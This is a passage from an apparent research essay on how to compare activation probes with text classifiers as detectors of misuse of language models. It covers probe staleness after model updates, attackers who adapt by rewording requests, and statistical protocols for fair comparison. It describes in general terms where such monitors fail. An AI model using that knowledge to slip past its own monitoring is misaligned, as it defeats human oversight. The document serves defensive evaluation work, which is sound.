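Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, and it seems to leave the activations nearly unchanged too. The results are not fully independent of each other, because they come from only two models and a few fine-tuning runs on each. Some also come from layers that an operator might never choose for a probe.

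Probes for personal data went stale most often. Over all the updates, 57% of their results fell by at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful prompts and 8% for prompts that the model should refuse. For harmful prompts, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, but the median TPR at an FPR of 1% fell by 10 percentage points. An operator who checked only the AUROC after an update could miss a serious loss of detection.

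The updated model's activations usually still contained the information, since probes that Duan retrained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix A that converts the new activations back into approximately the old ones. The old probe then scores A · x′ instead of x′, where x′ is the new activation vector.

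In a separate set of 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired them all. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard, but the typical result was much better. Probes for harmful prompts reached an AUROC of 0.954 to 0.958 after repair, compared with 0.951 before the update. Matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on correct pairing. AUROC alone doesn't show whether the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% also recovered.

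All of these updates kept the model's architecture. A new generation of model may have a different number of layers or longer activation vectors, in which case the operator needs a new probe or a way to transfer the old one. Lee and Kondor's probes lost about 0.01 to 0.05 AUROC in such a transfer.

### The cost of keeping a probe current

A text classifier that reads only users' requests gives the same scores whichever model it protects. One that also reads the model's answers may need adjusting if their style changes, but unlike a probe, it doesn't depend on the model's weights. A fair estimate of a probe's cost therefore includes both running it and retraining or realigning it after each update.

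Retraining a probe after a model update takes a modest amount of computation for a large service. If an operator retrains it on 70,000 prompts, the number that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used, the new model has to process each prompt once. A text classifier that needs 2% as much computation as the protected model would use the same amount to screen 3.5 million requests of similar length. If the service handles more requests than that between updates, the probe still uses less computation overall.

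Checking a probe after a model update may take more work than training it. The operator has to set the threshold again, which takes at least 2,995 independent harmless examples for an FPR of 0.1%, and refit any joint model that uses the probe's score. A company that hosts hundreds of customers' fine-tuned versions of a model would have to do this for each version. Duan shows that information available before an update helps predict which probes will fail, so operators can prioritise some of this work. Checking the 30% of probes with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler ways of choosing which probes to check.

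An outdated probe does the most damage as the first stage of a cascade, because even an excellent text classifier at a later stage cannot catch misuse that the probe doesn't pass on.

### Patients do not adapt to the test

Even with better data, the comparison with biomarkers is limited because people can adapt to a misuse detector. A patient's D-dimer level doesn't change because the hospital adopts a D-dimer test, but someone who wants help with a weapon has a reason to avoid detection and can reword a blocked request. The misuse attempts that occur after deployment therefore depend partly on the detector. Drug testing in sport is a closer parallel, because some athletes also try to avoid a positive result.

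On a fixed test set, the TPR is the chance that the detector flags one attempt. A persistent user needs only one attempt to get through. If a detector misses a share m of attempts and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts escapes is

1 − (1 − m)^k

If attempts are independent, a user who makes 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one past a detector that misses 5% of them, and an 18% chance if the detector misses 1%. A four-point difference in TPR therefore becomes a 46-point difference in the user's chance of success. Adding a probe could matter a great deal even if it raises the TPR only slightly, provided that it keeps catching attempts that get past the text classifier. The gain disappears if the same rewording gets past both. However, a user who needs 20 attempts usually triggers many alarms along the way and may lose their account.

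Most published comparisons between probes and cheaper methods used fixed collections of prompts. Many of those prompts are jailbreaks, but their writers did not adapt them to the detectors being compared. Fomin states that leave-one-dataset-out testing does not measure robustness to attackers who adapt, and cites Nasr and colleagues, who found that such attackers got past twelve recent defences. Duan did not test against attackers either.

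Anthropic's tests came closer, because the people who produced the 7,000 exchanges in *Constitutional Classifiers++* knew they were attacking safeguards. But the researchers scored the same recorded exchanges with every detector, so the attackers could not adapt separately to the text classifier, the probe and the combination. If the attackers had faced a text classifier at the time, they would have looked for its weaknesses rather than the probe's, and this would bias the comparison in the probe's favour. People later attacked the complete system, including the probe, but the attacks on the text-only cascade came from a separate exercise.

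False positive rates should be more stable than true positive rates, because ordinary users have no reason to make their requests look like misuse. A fixed test can give a reasonable estimate of how many false alarms a probe would add on similar traffic. But it measures detection only on misuse attempts that people have already made, and the probe's gain in detection could grow or vanish once attackers respond to it.

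## What would a convincing comparison look like?

Suppose an operator screens all its traffic with a fine-tuned text classifier and is considering adding a raw-activation probe. A study for that operator has to measure what the probe adds to the classifier. The order of the work matters because many faults in published comparisons come from choices researchers made after seeing the results. The same design works for an SAE probe, with a well-tuned raw-activation probe as the baseline instead of the text classifier.

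### The protocol

Before training anything, the researchers write a protocol. In it, they state the claim they will test, which here is that the probe and the classifier together catch more misuse than the classifier alone at the same FPR. They also state what an alarm will trigger, because the best detector for choosing conversations to review may not be the best for triggering bans. They then set the FPR the operator can accept, the value of p, and the smallest gain that would justify running the probe.

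Gao fixes eight things in advance: the event to predict, the information available to the baseline, the rule for when two cases count as the same request, the moment of scoring, the unit that can trigger an alarm, the baseline itself, the data and rule for setting thresholds, and the costs. Changing any of them later changes the question being tested. For example, a probe that fails to identify harmful requests may still predict which requests the model will refuse, and presenting refusal as the original target would hide that failure.

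*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends publishing protocols in advance to prevent "performance hacking", the search for an analysis that makes a model look good. It discusses 32 performance measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, so a researcher who has not committed to one could try many and report the most favorable.

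### Baselines at several costs

The study needs at least one baseline at each level of cost. A character-string classifier controls for vocabulary, a small fine-tuned language model controls for the benefit of labelled examples, and a large prompted model shows how much better the operator could do by spending more. Every baseline should have the same labelled examples, which the researchers can use to choose the prompted model's instructions.

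Giving each method equal effort is harder than giving each equal data. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each type of classifier, but they had already chosen the layer on which the raw-activation baselines did best, which may have put SAE probes at a disadvantage. They had also narrowed down the SAEs and the number of features by average performance on the test data, which favoured SAE probes. SAE probes still lost, so using the test data doesn't threaten the conclusion, but the choice of layer may have contributed to it.

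A fair budget covers every choice, including layers, pooling rules, training runs and prompts. Fine-tuning a language model takes far longer than training a probe, so giving each method the same number of attempts may be impractical. In that case, researchers can spend the same number of working hours on each method and report how many versions of each they tried.

The best baseline often depends on the data. Fomin found that one ready-made classifier was best on harmful requests and another on indirect injections at a low FPR, and Kramár and colleagues found no method that was best on all nine of their test sets. Comparing the probe with whichever baseline happens to be weak on a test set would be too lenient, but using the best baseline on each test set would be too strict, because live requests don't arrive labelled by dataset and no operator could switch classifiers to match.

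One fair solution is for the researchers to use development data to choose the baseline with the best expected result on the operator's mix of traffic, and keep it for every test set. If the operator can run several baselines at once, the researchers can combine them into one joint model and measure how much adding the probe improves it. Either way, they should also report results for each source separately, because a probe that adds nothing on plainly worded requests may still be worth running if it catches many more jailbreaks.

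### Splits and labels

The researchers then divide the data, keeping some sources entirely out of training and all versions of the same request together. Kramár and colleagues made one test set by applying a list of known jailbreaks to every short attack in another test set, and made a third by having a model rewrite short attacks as stories. They kept all three sets out of training. If they had split all the data at random, they would have tested the probe on reworded versions of attacks it was trained on.

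Such overlap also happens by accident. In LASR, Gao found 52 of the test requests in the data reserved for setting thresholds. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on 70 harmful requests and 70 harmless ones, paired by topic and phrasing. Both requests in such a pair should go in the same part of the data.

Labels can be uncertain even when people read every request carefully. *The Entanglement Wall* separates what a request asks for from what the user intends and is authorised to do. A security researcher and an attacker may paste in the same harmful instructions for different purposes, so the label should describe what the request asks for. At least two people who know the field should label each request and mark the borderline cases. The researchers can then repeat the analysis with those cases counted as harmful, counted as harmless, and left out.

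The people who assign labels should not see the detectors' scores. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a checklist for reporting medical prediction models, ask researchers to describe any such blinding and the qualifications of the people who judged the outcomes. Without blinding, a team that rechecks only the labels its probe disagrees with will find real mistakes, but every correction will favour the probe. Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels explain some of their detectors' apparent failures, so such corrections could affect the comparison.

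### Seeds, layers and thresholds

The next step is to fit the baseline, the probe and a joint model of their out-of-fold scores. Probe training usually starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and some seeds give better probes than others. When Kramár and colleagues kept the best of 100 seeds on validation data, the test error was 0.8 percentage points lower on average than with the median seed, and 0.3 points lower for the median type of probe. The type of probe mattered much more. With median seeds, the error was 6.4% for a mean-pooled linear probe and 2.5% for the best type.

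Picking the best seed or layer is legitimate if the choice uses only validation data, because an operator could do the same. However, the winner's validation score is still partly luck. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. They think much of the early improvement came from lucky seeds, and the designs gained less on test data than their validation scores had suggested. The baseline should have the same chance to benefit from luck, and the results should include the median seed as well as the chosen one.

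The researchers then set each system's threshold on harmless traffic reserved for this step, with enough examples to verify the FPR. Fomin's results show why the FPRs need to match. In the main comparison, the probe caught 30.6 percentage points more jailbreaks than Llama-Guard-3, but its FPR was 3.7%, compared with 3.0% for Llama-Guard-3. When both had an FPR of 3.0%, the probe's lead fell to 26.7 points.

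The harmless traffic should also be recent and of the kind the detector will screen. For short prompts, Kramár and colleagues deliberately set thresholds on prompts unrelated to coding instead, then tested on coding prompts. This is a demanding test of whether a threshold carries over to new traffic, but an operator who needs a specific FPR should not set thresholds this way.

A detector has to use a single threshold for every request, so scoring each harmful request above its harmless match isn't enough. *The Entanglement Wall* points out that a detector can do this while the two groups' scores still overlap. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 0.9 and 0.7 in one pair, and 0.5 and 0.3 in another. Any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless one at 0.7.

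Before the test, the researchers freeze the models, the thresholds and the analysis code. Gao published digital fingerprints of the frozen files, which would reveal any later change. Gao also reported a small correction to the threshold rule, which altered no decision. Cases that fail to run should stay in the record. Gao planned 1,190 test runs on AgentDojo, of which 1,165 finished, and did not replace the other 25. Replacing failures could bias the comparison if, for example, the hardest attacks also crashed the agent most often.

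### One test on the same requests

Suppose that the test set has 1,000 harmful requests. At equal FPRs, the text classifier catches 700 of them and the joint model catches 720:

| | Joint model catches | Joint model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier catches | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| Text classifier misses | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The systems agree on 900 requests, which provide no evidence about which one is better. McNemar's test uses only the 100 on which they disagree. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the joint model would win about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. It won 60, which is two standard deviations more. In general, if one system alone catches b requests and the other alone catches c, then

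z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and here z = (60 − 40) / √100 = 2.0. A value this far from zero would occur in about 5% of studies if the systems were equally good. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives 5.7%, so the evidence is borderline. The gain is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 4.

With 200 harmful requests and the same proportions, the joint model would win 12 disagreements and lose 8. That gives a z of 4 / √20, or about 0.9, and an interval for the same 2-point gain of −2.4 to 6.4 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases for assessing a medical model, but those figures concern how precisely a study measures one model's performance. A researcher needs nearly 2,000 harmful requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain when two systems disagree on 10% of cases.

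Treating the two results as if they came from separate sets of requests would discard most of this evidence. With 700 and 720 catches out of 1,000 each, the standard two-proportion test gives a z of only 1.0.

McNemar's test on harmful requests ignores false alarms, so it is valid evidence of added value only if both systems' thresholds give the same FPR. Otherwise, a text classifier could pass the test against itself just by using a lower threshold. If the lower threshold raised its TPR from 70% to 85% on 1,000 harmful requests, it would catch 150 requests that the original threshold missed and miss none that the original caught. That gives a z of 12.2, although nothing has been added to the classifier.

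Choosing thresholds from the test results causes a second problem. Among many possible thresholds, some will favour the joint model by luck, and the formula for z doesn't correct for picking among them. The same applies to choosing a seed, layer or baseline after the test. If the researchers want to compare several pairs of systems, the protocol should name one comparison as the main one or require stronger evidence for each.

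A few wrong labels can also change the result. If 5 of the 60 requests that only the joint model caught were actually harmless, those catches would become false alarms, the split would be 55 to 40, and z would fall to 1.5.

### Requests that come in groups

McNemar's test assumes the requests are independent, and jailbreak collections often break that assumption. If 30 of the joint model's 60 wins were variants of one trick, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to 30. Suppose the 1,000 requests form 100 groups of ten, and the differences between the systems have a correlation of 0.3 within each group. The variance of the measured gain is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as for independent requests, and z falls from 2.0 to about 1.0.

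A clustered bootstrap handles this by resampling whole groups of requests instead of single requests. Both systems must use the same resamples, or the comparison loses the benefit of pairing.

What counts as a group depends on the claim. For a claim about new users of a service, all requests from one user form a group, and for a claim about unfamiliar kinds of data, each source is a group. Tsatsos resampled prompts separately within each of three sources, so the intervals apply to new prompts from those sources, not to a fourth source. Gao resampled whole medical specialties for Models Under Pressure, which comes closer to testing performance on new material. With only three or four sources, no bootstrap can give a reliable interval for new ones, and a table with each source's result is more informative.

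Kramár and colleagues bootstrapped over training seeds and found that their selected probe beat a mean-pooled linear probe in every repetition. The ranking therefore didn't depend on a lucky training run. Every repetition used the same test sets, though, so the bootstrap didn't test whether the ranking would hold on different requests.

### From extra catches to a decision

In a service with 100 cases of misuse per million requests, a 2-point gain catches two more cases per million. If the false positive rates are exactly equal, net benefit rises by 2 at any p, but the test can only estimate those rates.

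Suppose the researchers also ran both systems on 100,000 harmless requests, and each system raised 100 false alarms, 50 of them on the same requests. The systems disagree on 100 harmless requests, so the 95% interval for the difference in false alarms is about 20 either way, or about 200 per million requests. At a p of 1%, 200 false alarms offset the benefit of two catches, which is the whole gain. Allowing for the uncertainty in both catches and false alarms, the interval for the change in net benefit runs from −0.8 to 4.8.

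Testing on a million harmless requests, with the same proportions, would narrow the interval to between −0.1 and 4.1. A large service can easily collect harmless requests, so a study has little reason to limit their number. Van Calster and colleagues generally recommend confidence intervals, except for measures of net benefit, where statisticians disagree about using them. The interval is still useful here because it shows whether more testing could change the decision.

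Pairing also makes live trials practical. The difference in net benefit depends only on requests that one system flags and the other doesn't, so people need to review only those, without searching the rest of the traffic for misuse that both systems missed. At the rates above, ten million live requests would contain about 1,000 cases of misuse. The systems would disagree on about 100 of those and on 10,000 harmless requests, so reviewers would read about 10,100 requests. The trial would not measure either system's TPR, but it would show how many more cases the joint model catches and how many more false alarms it raises.

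A convincing comparison would report what each method requires, including computation, reviewers' time, and the work of retraining the probe and resetting thresholds after each model update, as well as the harm to wrongly flagged users. Gao found that saving one layer's activations on a seven-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight at once. These figures don't include the time needed to run the probe.

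### Medical reporting standards and current practice

Medical researchers have turned most of these steps into formal guidance. The 27-item TRIPOD+AI checklist covers both machine learning and older statistical methods. Besides describing the labelling, researchers who follow it justify the number of cases, explain how they tuned the model and found its thresholds, give confidence intervals, and state where to find the protocol, data and code. Collins, Moons and colleagues stress that the checklist is for reporting a study, not conducting one, so a badly designed comparison could comply with every item.

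Other tools are for judging a study's design. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is for assessing the quality and risk of bias of prediction models. QUADAS-C (2021) is for studies that compare two or more tests. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, assessors using QUADAS-C check whether patients either had both tests or were randomly assigned to one, and whether the people interpreting one test knew the result of the other.

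Tests of misuse detectors need both arrangements. A paired comparison works for recorded requests, since both detectors can score the same ones. People attacking a live system should each face only one detector, because what they learn from the first would help them against the second. Randomly assigning them to the text classifier or the joint model would show whether the probe still improves detection when attackers try to evade it.

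*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting four results for any medical prediction model: the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases and non-cases. Studies of misuse detectors nearly always report the AUROC or a variant of it, but seldom report the other three.

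The guidance also differs from current practice on partial AUROC, which some researchers on misuse detectors prefer in its log-space form. Van Calster and colleagues reject it, arguing that a limit on the FPR has no fixed justification because the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common the disease is. This objection is weaker when misuse is so rare that nearly every alarm is false. An FPR of 0.1% then means about 1,000 alarms per million requests with any detector, so limiting the FPR also limits reviewers' workload, though it can't replace net benefit.

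Their case against F1 and accuracy applies fully. They tested ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women and found 23% more cancers than it had predicted. Correcting the probabilities improved log loss and the Brier score but worsened accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold doctors often use, so a researcher who relied on F1 would have rejected the correction.

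Published studies of misuse detectors follow the reporting standards unevenly. Kramár and colleagues explain how they chose each probe's threshold, but their main results table has no intervals. They also swept their cascade's thresholds on test data, which they consider acceptable because only one quantity varied.

Developers have good reason not to publish requests for help with weapons, but they could publish the scores. Gao released frozen scores and labels that let others recalculate the results. If developers published each system's verdict, the label and a group code for each prompt, an outsider could repeat McNemar's test and the clustered bootstrap without reading anything dangerous.

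The table below scores the main comparisons on the steps above. It leaves out Bricken and colleagues, who presented their results as preliminary. It has no columns for net benefit or full cost, because none of these studies reports either. Kramár and colleagues' weighted error comes closest to net benefit, and several studies estimate computation but not the cost of reviews and upkeep. "Extra catches" means an interval for how many more cases the joint model catches than the baseline at thresholds fixed beforehand.

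| Study | Candidate and baseline | Baseline trained for the task | Tested on new sources | Joint model | Thresholds set before test | Interval for extra catches | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Raw-activation probe, language models | Yes | Yes | Cascade only | No | No | What the probe's score adds to a text classifier's |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Raw-activation probe, words and language models | Yes | Yes | Plain average | No | No | Text classifiers trained on the labels added for the probe |
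| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Raw-activation probe, language models | Yes | Yes | Yes, weight chosen on test data | Yes | No | The size of the gain |
| Kramár and colleagues | Raw-activation probe, language models | No | Yes | Cascade only | Probe only | No | A fine-tuned text classifier |
| Gao | Raw-activation probe, words and language-model forecasts | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | A direct test of misuse |
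| Fomin | Raw-activation probe, language models | No | Yes | No | No | No | Text classifiers trained with the same datasets left out |
| Tsatsos | Raw-activation probe, words | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | A language-model classifier |
| Kale and Vishwanath | Raw-activation probe, words | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Misuse by users, as opposed to prompt injection |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | SAE probe, raw-activation probe | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Detection at a low FPR |
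| Smith and colleagues | SAE probe, raw-activation probe | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | A test hard enough to reveal a gain |
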